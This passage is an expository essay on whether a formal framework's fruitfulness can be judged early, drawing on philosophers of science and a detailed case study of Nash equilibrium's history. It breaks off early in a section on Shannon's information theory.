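# Can the fruitfulness of a new formal framework be judged early?

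## What it means for a framework to be fruitful, and why early judgement is hard

A formal framework is a set of definitions, together with the theorems and methods they support, for posing and solving a class of problems. One example is Nash equilibrium, a central idea of game theory, which is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, is another. Bayesian networks are a third. They are diagrams showing which variables depend directly on which others, and computers can use them to reason about the probabilities of many variables together. Researchers now use all three frameworks routinely, but when each first appeared, nobody had yet done the work that would show its value. Editors, funders and graduate students still had to decide whether it deserved their time.

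The usual view is that a framework's fruitfulness can be judged only after decades of later theorems and applications. But researchers must choose what to work on in the meantime. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while checking each one takes time, energy and money. AI systems that can draft new frameworks will make this problem worse. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, start from Peirce's remark and argue that choosing what to study resembles investing under uncertainty.

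Fruitfulness is how much new and useful work a framework makes possible beyond the problems its authors built it for. An early indicator is a feature of a framework, or of its reception, that people can observe within about five years and that someone claims predicts fruitfulness.

### Frameworks, theorems and theories

A theorem answers one question. Once other mathematicians have checked the proof, the answer stands, and its importance depends on the question. A framework supplies the terms in which people state further questions, so it can be a waste of effort even if all its theorems are correct.

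Observation can support or overturn an empirical theory. Matching coastlines and fossils supported Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, but it lacked a plausible mechanism, and for decades geologists gave it little credit. Studies of ancient magnetism and the spreading sea floor then won it wide acceptance in the late 1960s (Keas 2017, *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*). No measurement could vindicate the definition of Nash equilibrium in this way. Experiments can show that people in some game do not play an equilibrium, which makes the concept a poor guide to their behaviour, but the definition survives. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, similarly held that exact definitions are never right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for a purpose. Where he could, he placed them inside larger systems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia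 of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* describes as constructed languages with their own relations of logical consequence. Researchers can do little with a definition on its own, but the rules of the surrounding system let them calculate with it.

The line between formal frameworks and empirical theories is not always sharp. General relativity and string theory combine mathematical frameworks with claims about the physical world. Most of the philosophical writing on fruitfulness deals with theories of this mixed kind or with wholly empirical ones. Its lessons apply only partly to purely formal frameworks, because these make no predictions of their own that could fail.

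### What fruitfulness consists in

Carnap's account fits formal work most directly. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he discussed explication, the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one, and required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. He considered a concept fruitful if people can use it to formulate many laws (empirical laws for concepts that describe the world, theorems for logical concepts). Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, compare these requirements with those of the logician Alfred Tarski, who had asked only that a formal definition be correct in form and capture the core of the informal notion. They consider fruitfulness, which Carnap added, the most interesting and least developed of his requirements.

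They also find a tension between fruitfulness and similarity. A formal concept can teach less the closer it stays to the informal one, but moving away from it weakens the case for reading its theorems as results about the original subject. A critic who complains in the first year that a framework distorts its subject may therefore have found either a defect or the feature that will make the framework useful.

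Carnap's criterion is a weak test in a framework's first five years, because few people have had time to prove anything. Simply counting theorems would not work either, because any set of definitions has endless consequences and most of them are worthless.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a theory fruitful if it reveals new phenomena or unnoticed relationships among known ones. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, points out that this leaves open whether the theory must already have done so or only show promise of doing so; Kuhn's other remarks suggest he meant at least the promise. The philosopher Ernan McMullin called the first proven fertility and the second untested fertility. He thought proven fertility was evidence that a theory is true and took less interest in untested fertility, although that is the kind people have to assess when they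 judge a new framework.

A whole research programme can also be fruitful, in the sense that it has the capacity to develop. On this view, an evaluator should look at the questions its members ask and at their heuristics, the rules of thumb they use to generate hypotheses. The number of hypotheses alone doesn't show that a programme is fruitful. For example, the leading school of evolutionary psychology asks what function a mental trait evolved to serve, and its members have produced a great many hypotheses. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd objects that this question can only be answered by citing an adaptation, whereas a question about all the evolutionary factors behind a trait could also be answered by citing a by-product. If she is right, the school has produced so many hypotheses partly because its question is narrow. Questions and heuristics are visible from the first publications, which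 helps with early judgement, but people mostly learn whether a heuristic is reliable from its results.

Chris Haufe's book *Fruitfulness* (2024) emphasizes surprise, defining fruitfulness as "the unexpected production of multiple families of solvable problems" (quoted in Schindler and Duerr's *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*, 2025). One of his examples is Newton's celestial mechanics, which applies equally to elliptical orbits and to orbits that follow any other conic section, such as a parabola. The problems in a family share a pattern of argument, so solving one gives grounds to expect that the others can be solved too. An evaluator cannot list unexpected benefits in advance and can at most watch for the first few surprises.

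Daniel Nolan doubts that fertility is a separate merit. In *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, Nolan (1999) points out that if a fertile theory is one that raises many new problems, it is odd to praise it for fertility, because that means praising it for being in difficulties. New problems are welcome only if work on them improves the theory, for example by widening its scope or sharpening its predictions. Untested fertility is therefore valuable only as a chance of gaining some other virtue.

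Suppose a theory's supporters have repaired and extended it through three versions, V1, V2 and V3, to meet new findings, and a new rival, U1, now matches V3 in everything but its record. McMullin would prefer V3 for its proven fertility. Nolan explains this preference by looking at the general idea shared by all the V versions. That idea was proposed before the later findings came in, so its success with them is a kind of advance confirmation. The general idea behind U1 has been tested only against evidence its authors already knew. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives no extra credit for advance confirmation should give V3 none for its history.

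If the reduction works, asking a referee whether a framework is fertile is too vague. It is better to ask which virtue further work is likely to increase, and how likely the increase is. Nolan sensibly adds the condition that judging an approach's fertility must be easier than carrying out the improvements. He also maintains that people can judge this with some accuracy before the outcome is known, and that they must, since nobody can fund everything. He offers no evidence about how accurate these judgements are.

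### Pursuit, acceptance and the puzzle of promise

In 1977 Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, two decisions that people often confuse. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means judging it worth elaborating and applying to new cases, without any commitment to its truth. An analogy with a successful theory is a poor reason to believe a new one, but it may be a good reason to spend a year working on it. Physicists, for example, study the Ising model of magnetism even though they know it grossly distorts real magnets.

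The distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it matters more for formal frameworks than for most theories, because specialists can settle acceptance in the narrow sense by checking the proofs. Whether to pursue the framework remains open. Lichtenstein draws on cases from sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology to argue that many apparent disputes about which theory is currently better are really about which one deserves pursuit, or which problems matter most. The same may be true of hostile early reviews of a framework, since a reviewer who finds it uninteresting may still accept its theorems.

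Laudan judged whether a research tradition was worth pursuing by how fast it had recently been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer object, citing the history of general relativity. Physicists worked on Einstein's theory intensively from 1915 to the late 1920s. Between about 1925 and 1955 the subject stagnated and drifted out of the mainstream, then revived in the mid to late 1950s, with more researchers and more results. Under a rule that required rapid progress, physicists in 1940 should have dropped it. The rate of progress depends partly on how many people are working on a theory, which depends partly on fashion.

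Haufe's "puzzle of promise" is what could justify a scientist in leaving an established paradigm, which has solved many problems, for a new one that has yet to do so. Kuhn's early answer was faith. Haufe argues that some results, even incomplete ones, show a way of setting up problems that practitioners can apply to other problems, as certain seventeenth-century results did for mathematicians before the calculus was in place. He thinks practitioners can tell almost at once whether such an analogy between problems is apt, and that simplicity and symmetry help them because they make problems easier to solve.

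Schindler and Duerr object that Haufe says little about what makes a problem solvable and almost nothing about how to get a theory that works, which is what an evaluator most needs to know. They also reject his suggestion that solved problems contribute nothing to promise, since an early success plausibly gives some inductive reason to expect more. Kuehn (2026), in *Chris Haufe. Fruitfulness*, is more sympathetic. He prefers a modest version of the thesis, that scientists value solvability because it leads to the most solutions in the end, and he thinks Haufe argues better when he avoids implying that scientists care little for solutions.

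Haufe treats the validity of an analogy as largely a matter of agreement among practitioners, a view Schindler and Duerr regard as more relativist than anything in Kuhn. If agreement makes an analogy apt, early enthusiasm can hardly be mistaken, so a historical test would be pointless. There would also be no good way to describe a framework that excited its first users and later disappointed them. Haufe's appeal to ease of use faces an older objection. W. V. O. Quine, on whom he draws, claimed that fertility follows from simplicity and familiarity. Nolan replied that quantum theory was very unfamiliar at first and proved enormously fertile, while plenty of everyday folk theories are simple, familiar and barren.

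Duerr and Fischer offer the most developed alternative. The evaluator compares a project's expected gain with the effort it needs. The expected gain depends on the value of the possible results and the chance of reaching them. A project is preferable if it offers a larger expected gain for the same effort, or the same expected gain for less effort. Occasionally a project is almost certain to produce something of value. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, promised to be informative whether physicists found the Higgs boson or excluded it.

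Frameworks usually differ in both their possible gain and the effort they require, so comparing them takes judgement. Duerr and Fischer measure gain by the theoretical virtues that further work may realise, among them accuracy, unifying power, consistency and fertility. They weigh this against mental effort, which is lower when an idea is simple, connects with established knowledge or comes with a plan for its own development. No formula combines the two. A competent and impartial evaluator ranks the virtues, compares the ranking with past achievements that seem exemplary and with a general outlook on science, and adjusts all of these until they cohere. Evaluators who do this conscientiously may still disagree.

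Duerr and Fischer describe what a reasonable judgement looks like but make no claim about how often such judgements turn out to be right. They call their paper programmatic, leave detailed case studies aside, and treat whether well-founded pursuit ends in progress as a separate question. They cite with approval an argument by Pitts that, until the late 1910s, an alternative to general relativity was the better candidate for pursuit if one gave moderate weight to simplicity and conservatism. So a judgement can be sound at the time and still favour a theory that proves less successful. A fair historical test has to record both what the evidence supported at the time and how things turned out.

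### Seven early indicators

Keas counts fruitfulness, durability and practical applicability as virtues that a theory can show only over time. A new framework can therefore offer at best signs of fruitfulness, and seven of these are worth testing.

- Recovery of known results is the derivation of earlier accepted results as special cases. McMullin held that a theory must first of all account for the data already in hand, and a framework that cannot reproduce what its field knows is in trouble. Success proves less, since the authors knew the results and could shape their definitions to fit.
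- A general existence or limit theorem establishes that every problem in a stated class has a solution of some kind, or that no method can beat a certain bound. It is the nearest formal counterpart to Haufe's family of solvable problems. A proof that a solution exists may give no way of finding it, however.
- Unexpected unification is the discovery that a framework covers problems or results that its authors did not have in view. Keas separates the unity that a theory has from the outset, when it explains more kinds of fact than its rivals with no more content, from the unity that later work reveals. Only the later sort can surprise anyone, and authors cannot easily build it in.
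- Novel prediction is a consequence of the framework that its authors did not use in building it and that others can check independently. Duerr and Fischer report that scientists tend to take such successes as tentative signs of more to come, though philosophers still dispute whether evidence counts for more because it arrived late.
- A workable method of calculation lets a researcher of ordinary skill get answers. Duerr and Fischer borrow from the philosopher Imre Lakatos the idea of a powerful positive heuristic, a set of hints about how to extend and repair a theory. Newtonian celestial mechanics had one, and with its help astronomers produced ever more refined models of the solar system.
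- Lack of rivals means that nobody has found another framework for the same job, a fact on which Richard Dawid has rested part of his case for string theory. It may also mean that few people have looked.
- Quick uptake is rapid growth in the number of people who use the framework. General relativity's thirty lean years are a warning against reading much into slow uptake, and the pull of fashion is a warning about the fast kind.

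These signs appear at different times. A careful reader can check on the day of publication whether a framework recovers known results, contains a general theorem and supplies a method of calculation. Unification and prediction usually depend on work by other people, who must first decide to pursue the framework. Five years may be too short for either to appear, and a framework that nobody takes up will show neither, whatever its merits.

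### Hindsight and the missing failures

Anyone who looks for these signs in the past already knows which frameworks proved fruitful, so the signs that pointed the right way stand out. The revival of general relativity in the 1950s is much of the reason it now seems obvious that physicists in 1940 should have kept working on it. The only remedy is to restrict the evidence to what an informed reader could have known roughly five years after a framework appeared, including the objections to it, and to ask whether that knowledge would have led to the right verdict.

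A less visible distortion comes from studying only the frameworks that survived. Duerr and Fischer expect evaluators to calibrate their ranking of virtues on achievements such as Bohr's model of the atom, relativity and the modern synthesis in evolutionary biology. All of these are winners. An evaluator who studies them can learn what winners have in common, but cannot learn whether the losers had it too, and the value of a sign depends on exactly that. In terms of probability,

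odds of fruitfulness after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of fruitful frameworks with the sign ÷ share of other frameworks with the sign).

As an invented example, suppose that one new framework in twenty proves fruitful and that 90 per cent of the fruitful ones recover known results. If 60 per cent of the others also do, then learning that a framework recovers known results raises the probability that it is fruitful from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the others do, the probability rises to about 32 per cent. A study of successes alone can estimate the 90 per cent figure, but not the share of unfruitful frameworks that recover known results.

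Failures are therefore essential cases to study. Nolan mentions phlogiston theory, the old account of burning, and the mechanics of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Scientists abandoned both, though both were fairly fertile in their day. Among formal frameworks, catastrophe theory, a mathematics of sudden change that drew great excitement in the 1970s, is the best-known disappointment. String theory is useful for a different reason. Physicists have pursued it for decades without a decisive experimental test, so its outcome is still open and nobody can judge its early signs with hindsight.

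A handful of cases cannot give reliable percentages, but it can refute strong claims. One framework that showed an early sign of promise and then disappointed is enough to show that the sign does not guarantee fruitfulness, and one success without the sign shows that it is not necessary. The recorded failures are also a biased sample, because historians write about frameworks that were famous before they failed. This alone will make quick uptake look common among failures, and most frameworks that nobody took up have left no history to examine.

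## Nash equilibrium: a general theorem in 1950, wide use decades later

In November 1949 John Nash, a doctoral student in mathematics at Princeton, sent a note of about one page to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In it he defined what economists now call Nash equilibrium and proved that every game in a very large class has one. Most economists took little notice of the work for almost thirty years after the note appeared, but Nash shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for it.

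### The definition and the existence proof

A game in Nash's sense has a set of players, a finite list of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff to every player for each combination of pure strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan of play. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and a player who mixes counts the average payoff, weighted by those probabilities. Let s be a combination of strategies, one for each player. It is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every other strategy rᵢ open to that player,

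uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else.

Some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability one half.

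Nash showed in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium. The proof has five steps.

1. A player with two pure strategies has a line segment of possible mixtures, a player with three has a triangle, and so on. Together these shapes form a space in which each point is a full combination of strategies. The space is closed, bounded and convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
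2. For each combination s, collect every combination t in which each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others do in s. The rule that leads from s to this set is the best-reply correspondence. The set is never empty, because one of a player's finitely many pure strategies must pay at least as well as the rest.
3. The set is convex. Expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so if two mixtures are both best replies, any blend of them earns the same and is a best reply too.
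4. The correspondence has a closed graph. Take a sequence of combinations that approaches s, and best replies to them that approach t. Then t is a best reply to s. If some player had a strictly better reply to s, it would also do better against combinations very close to s, because payoffs vary continuously, and the replies in the sequence could not all have been best.
5. Shizuo Kakutani had proved in 1941 that a correspondence with these properties must have a fixed point, a point that belongs to its own image. Here a fixed point is a combination of strategies that is a best reply to itself, and that is an equilibrium.

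The coin game shows why the third step is needed. The matching player's best reply jumps from tails to heads as the opponent's probability of heads passes one half. At exactly one half, every mixture is a best reply. These mixtures connect the two replies, and without them there might be no fixed point.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof that needs only L. E. J. Brouwer's older fixed-point theorem. He defined a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards pure strategies that would earn more than the player's current mixture, then rescales them to add up to one. If the rule leaves a combination of mixtures unchanged, no pure strategy earns more than the player's mixture, so the combination is an equilibrium. Neither proof gives a practical way to find an equilibrium.

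### A worked duopoly

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot had studied competition between two sellers in 1838. He imagined two owners of mineral springs who have no production costs and each choose how much to sell. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output. If the other firm sells q₂, a firm that sells q₁ earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is largest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Both firms satisfy this condition only when each sells 4. The price is then 4 and each earns 16.

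Both firms could earn more by agreeing to sell 3 each. The price would then be 6, and each would earn 18. But if one firm sells 3, the other's best reply is to sell 4.5. This lowers the price to 4.5, and the firm that sells more earns 20.25 while its partner earns 13.5. Each firm therefore has a reason to break the agreement, so selling 3 each is not an equilibrium.

Cournot also described how the firms reach the equilibrium. Each adjusts in turn to the other's latest output. Starting from 3, the successive replies are 4.5, 3.75, 4.125 and so on, approaching 4. Economists argued about this process for decades, as Streb (2015) recounts in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, because each firm expects its rival's output to stay put although it has just seen that output change. Nash's definition avoids this dispute because it requires only that neither firm can gain by changing its output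 alone, which is true at 4 and 4 however the firms got there.

Nash's theorem did not cover Cournot's model, because a firm can choose any quantity and so has infinitely many strategies. Glicksberg (1952) soon extended Kakutani's theorem and proved that equilibria exist in games with a continuous range of strategies and continuous payoffs.

### What was on record by 1955

John von Neumann had proved in 1928 that in any two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain value whatever the opponent does. Nash pointed out that this result, the minimax theorem, is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium in such games. Nash's theorem therefore included the central result of the existing theory as a special case, and also covered games with any number of players and any payoffs.

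Economists had also noticed the link with Cournot. Robert Leonard, a historian of economics, suspects that the economist Martin Shubik, Nash's fellow student, read Nash's idea back into Cournot years later. Streb replies by citing the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who reported in 1953 that Kenneth Arrow and others had observed that Nash's solution, applied to the mineral-water example, essentially corresponds to Cournot's. Streb also thinks that Nash had never read Cournot. If so, Nash had not built Cournot's result into his framework, and recovering it was a small, unexpected unification, visible within four years.

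Nash also had a plan for the rest of game theory. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, had analysed games with more than two players through the coalitions that players might form. Nash proposed to treat bargaining over an agreement as moves in a larger game without binding agreements, and then to look for that game's equilibria. In 1953 he did this for two bargainers who state their demands simultaneously. That game has infinitely many equilibria, but Nash singled out one by considering small disturbances to the game, and it agreed with a bargaining solution he had derived from axioms in 1950.

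Arrow and Gerard Debreu were early users of the concept, applying it in 1954 to the question of whether a set of prices exists that balances supply and demand in all markets at once. This was a central problem in the theory of markets where no one behaves strategically, although Nash's concept describes strategic players. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, reports that Nash's theorem directly inspired the early proofs that such prices exist.

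The experiments were less encouraging. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, asked two people to play the following game one hundred times. Payoffs are in cents, with the row player's first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

Row 2 always pays the row player more than row 1, and column 1 always pays the column player more than column 2. The only equilibrium is to play row 2 and column 1 every time, which over a hundred rounds earns the row player nothing and the column player 50 cents. Had they always played row 1 and column 2, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. The pair whose play Flood reported in detail earned 40 and 65 cents. The game was the first version of what is now called the prisoner's dilemma, and *On the Early History of Experimental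 Economics* (Roth, 1993) describes the disagreement over the result. Dresher and Flood took it as evidence against equilibrium. Nash replied that a hundred rounds between the same two people make one long game, in which it is nearly an equilibrium for each to cooperate until the other stops. He suggested changing partners and withholding information about earlier choices until the end. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their interpretation.

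Nash himself worked on the next RAND study, with G. K. Kalisch, John Milnor and E. D. Nering. Their 1954 report covered several small games with more than two players. They concealed opponents' identities, allowed only a few kinds of bid and counter-bid, and paid people in proportion to their scores. They found mixed support for the hypotheses they tested. As Roth recounts, they advised later experimenters not to keep the same group together, since people treat repeated play as one complicated game. They also recommended asymmetrical games, because players in symmetrical ones tended to settle on equal shares.

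According to Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, quoted in the blog post *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015), the results weakened the designers' confidence in game theory, and Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction. That was a strong conclusion to draw from small experiments that dealt mainly with games of coalition and agreement. They tested how well game theory describes behaviour, but hardly tested Nash's concept.

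### The verdict open to a judge in 1955

An informed mathematician in 1955 had good reasons to recommend further work. The existence theorem was general, the minimax theorem followed from it, and Arrow and Debreu had put the idea to a use that Nash's papers do not mention. Glicksberg's extension suggested that the method would apply more widely. All this evidence was available within five years, and it correctly suggested that the framework would be fruitful.

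Other early signs wrongly suggested that the framework would not be fruitful. Equilibria could be calculated in simple cases such as the duopoly, but there was no workable general method. Nash solved a three-person poker game with one-card hands, but only through a long elimination of possibilities, and he warned that much more complex games might need approximate computation. The theory of coalitions, a prominent rival, attracted more attention at first. Myerson notes with disappointment that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Nash's work only a perfunctory mention in the preface to their 1953 edition.

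Nash equilibrium reproduced Cournot's model, but this impressed few economists because many thought the model was wrong. In 1949 William Fellner had criticised its account of how firms adjust, and a theory that led to the same outputs was open to the same objection. Recovering a known result counts in a framework's favour only for people who accept the result. Mathematicians accepted the minimax theorem as established fact, so recovering it carried weight with them.

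Laudan distinguishes between pursuing a theory and accepting it. By that distinction, a judge in 1955 could reasonably have recommended developing the framework while doubting that it described how anyone behaves. The RAND results bore on whether it described behavior. Milnor's loss of interest shows how easily disappointing results on that question can lead someone to stop pursuing a framework.

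### The years of neglect

There is strong evidence that Nash equilibrium was neglected at first. Giocoli's *Nash Equilibrium* (2004) cites a count in which the 1950 paper received only 63 citations from 1966 to 1983, about three and a half a year. Von Neumann's 1928 paper received 50. Guillermo Owen's widely used game theory textbook mentioned Nash equilibrium on only two of its more than 300 pages. According to Giocoli, the concept became standard textbook material in economics only with David Kreps's *A Course in Microeconomic Theory* in 1990.

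The citation count has limits, though the paper looks like a clear example of what citation researchers call delayed recognition. The count begins sixteen years after publication, so it gives no information about the first five years. It also covers only one paper, and authors could cite the longer 1951 article instead or use the concept without citing anything. Still, the evidence from textbooks makes it unlikely that the count missed wide use.

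Giocoli argues that economists neglected Nash equilibrium because they wanted to know how people reach an equilibrium. In the 1930s Friedrich Hayek, John Hicks and others had come to define equilibrium as a state in which people's plans are compatible. Economists after the war still saw how people learn enough about one another to reach such a state as a central problem. Nash's published papers contained a definition of equilibrium and a fixed-point proof that equilibria exist, which did not help economists study that learning process.

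Nash's doctoral thesis ended with two pages on how to interpret equilibrium, which he cut from the 1951 article. In what he called the "mass-action" interpretation, each position in the game has a large population of possible players. In each round, one randomly chosen person from each population plays, and within each population the pure strategies appear with stable frequencies. Players need not understand the game. They only learn from experience which of their own pure strategies have the highest average payoff, and use those. The frequencies then form an equilibrium, because a combination of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when players give positive probability only to their best pure strategies.

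Giocoli argues that these pages could have interested the economists who ignored the theory. Those economists saw only the other interpretation, in which perfectly informed and perfectly rational players work out the equilibrium by reasoning. Nash had called it strongly "rationalistic and idealizing" in the thesis, and Shubik and Hurwicz objected to its assumptions in the early 1950s. Publication in the *Annals of Mathematics* also limited the theory's reach, since few economists read the journal and many had little mathematical training.

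The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks, on the contrary, that the mass-action interpretation would have hurt Nash equilibrium, because it resembled Cournot's discredited story of adjustment. In his view, economists liked the concept because it freed them from describing any process of adjustment. Giocoli replies that Binmore's argument would predict quick success, whereas economists were slow to adopt the concept. In 1959 Shubik built a theory of competition on Nash equilibrium and presented Cournot's solution as purely static, but most economists who studied markets with few sellers were not persuaded.

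Giocoli makes the better case on timing, but the stronger claim, that the missing pages would have changed the outcome, is doubtful. Nash's argument assumes that the frequencies are already stable. It shows that a resting point must be an equilibrium, but not whether play comes to rest, which was much of what the economists wanted to know. A similar argument appeared in 1957 in R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's book *Games and Decisions*, without ending the neglect.

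Myerson, who contributed to the later theory, describes the same history as a turning point and compares Nash's impact on social science with that of the discovery of the double helix on biology. He argues that before Nash, economists had one general method, the theory of prices, which suited situations with clear property rights and competitive markets but not bargaining between people with different information, or the inside of a firm. His best example is a game that Richard Stone described in 1948 when reviewing von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. A seller has a single object and there are two possible buyers, one who values it more and one who knows more about prices. Stone analysed the game by asking which coalitions would form, and this left out what the informed buyer might conceal. In Nash's approach, what each buyer chooses to reveal is a move in the game.

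On Myerson's account, the framework spread slowly partly because attention went to coalitions and partly because it was unfinished. Economists who tried to apply it met technical problems that took decades to solve. This explanation fits the timing of the rise better than Giocoli's, since wide use came after the technical work. Giocoli's better fits the early objections, because Hurwicz and Shubik criticized what the theory assumed players could know. The two explanations are compatible, although Myerson writes from the side that prevailed and says little about why others stayed away.

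### What later work added

The original definition assumes that the players know one another's payoffs. In three papers of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi removed this restriction. He treated private information as the result of a chance move that assigns each player a type at the start of the game. Everyone knows the probabilities, but each player learns only their own type. A strategy specifies what a player would do as each type, and Nash's condition applies as before.

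In the duopoly, suppose the second firm's cost per unit is either 0 or 3, with equal probability, and only that firm knows which. In equilibrium the first firm sells 4.5. The second sells 3.75 if its cost is 0 and 2.25 if its cost is 3. Its average is 3, and the first firm's best reply to that is 4.5. If the second firm's cost is 0, it sells less than the 4 it would sell if its rival knew its cost, because the rival has allowed for the chance that the cost is 3. Myerson reports that Harsanyi's model became the standard framework for the economics of information. The model also covered older results. William Vickrey had published an important analysis of auctions in 1961, in a specialised finance journal, and leading theorists had found it hard to fit into the theory of competitive markets. With Harsanyi's model, later economists could treat an auction as a game with private information.

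Reinhard Selten dealt with a different weakness, which is that some Nash equilibria depend on plans a player would not want to carry out. Suppose that the first firm now chooses its output before the second, and that the second firm plans to sell 4 whatever happens. The first firm's best reply is 4, and the second has no reason to change its plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the plan is not credible, because if the first firm sold 6, the second would earn 8 by selling 4 and 9 by selling 3. Selten's refinements, published in 1965 and 1975, exclude such equilibria. In the equilibrium that remains, the first firm sells 6 and earns 18, while the second sells 3 and earns 9.

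Selten's 1965 paper was about markets with few sellers, and the same method also clarified an old dispute about such markets. In 1883 Joseph Bertrand objected to Cournot's model because firms choose prices, not quantities. If buyers of an identical product go to the cheaper seller, the owners of Cournot's two springs undercut each other until the price reaches zero. Cournot's and Bertrand's answers, which economists long treated as rival solutions to one problem, are Nash equilibria of two different games, one in quantities and one in prices. An industrial economist can therefore ask which game a given market resembles.

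John Maynard Smith and George Price took game theory into biology in 1973. In their models, a strategy is an inherited behaviour and the payoff is the number of offspring. Animals do not reason strategically, and behaviours that produce more offspring become more common. Streb regards this as a development of Nash's adaptive interpretation, which Nash had cut from the article. If no rare mutant can do better against a population that follows a certain strategy, that strategy is a best reply to itself, and therefore a Nash equilibrium. Nash's articles proposed applications to poker and to cooperative games, so this was the most surprising extension. It came twenty-three years after his first note, too late to be counted by anyone judging the framework within five years.

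In 1974 Robert Aumann defined correlated equilibrium, which allows for any communication the players might have before they choose. Correlated equilibria satisfy a simple system of linear inequalities and are often much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

### The dispute over what the concept means

None of this settled why we should expect people to play an equilibrium. Kreps attributes to most game theorists the view that if players somehow reach an agreement, only an equilibrium can hold without enforcement, because otherwise someone would gain by breaking it. This condition is necessary, but it does not explain how players reach the agreement, and it ignores the possibility that several might break it together. The difficulty grows when a game has many equilibria. Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine that they and a partner would share $100 if, without communicating, they wrote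 down claims that added up to no more than that. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium. Schelling argued that people manage to coordinate because some outcomes, such as an equal split, are prominent. That prominence comes from shared culture or habit, which Nash's definition leaves out.

Since the late 1970s another group of theorists has asked what players would have to know to reach an equilibrium. Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang proved in 1988 that if the players' payoffs, rationality and beliefs are all common knowledge, their beliefs form an equilibrium. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Giocoli considers this a poor justification for the concept, because the requirements are so demanding and because Nash and von Neumann both refused to treat an opponent's choice as a matter of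 probability. Myerson grants that perfect rationality describes people badly, but argues that equilibrium is useful for judging institutions. If a rule produces bad results even among people who understand their situation and pursue their interests, the rule is at fault, and educating people will not fix it.

These answers lead to different standards of success. The RAND experiments count against equilibrium if it is a forecast of behaviour, but matter much less if it is a test for the design of institutions. In 2004 Giocoli still wrote that the concept had no compelling interpretation, although by then economists used it throughout their subject. The economists who held back in the 1950s were right that such an interpretation was missing, but the framework proved fruitful without one.

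## Information theory: quick recognition, and claims beyond communication that were cut back

Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Laboratories, founded information theory with a 1948 paper, two years before Nash's note on equilibrium appeared. Like Nash, he proved a very general theorem but had no practical method to go with it. Engineers still took up his work within about three years, and by 1956 Shannon was warning in print that scientists in other fields expected too much of it. Coding theorists did not build codes that came close to the limit he had proved until the 1990s, which is why people often claim that information theory proved itself only late.

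### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Shannon wanted to measure how much information a source of messages produces, whatever the messages mean. If a source emits symbol i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits per symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. An engineer can write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, and a long message then takes 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, where a code with equal lengths takes 2. No code from which a reader can recover every message does better.

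Shannon also proved that this formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three reasonable conditions. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and give the same total when one choice is split into two successive choices. He added that his theory did not need this result, and that the real justification of the definitions "will reside in their implications". In Carnap's terms, he was asking readers to judge the concept by its fruitfulness.

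On a noisy channel, the receiver gets a signal y that may differ from the signal x that the sender chose. The information that gets through is the uncertainty about x beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once the receiver has seen y:

I = H(x) − H(x | y) = H(y) − H(y | x).

This quantity is now known as mutual information. Suppose a sender transmits 1,000 binary digits a second and the noise changes one in every hundred. Mutual information gives a rate of 919 bits a second, which is less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly because the receiver doesn't know which ones are wrong. If the noise changed half the digits, 500 a second would still arrive correctly, but the rate would be 0 because the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

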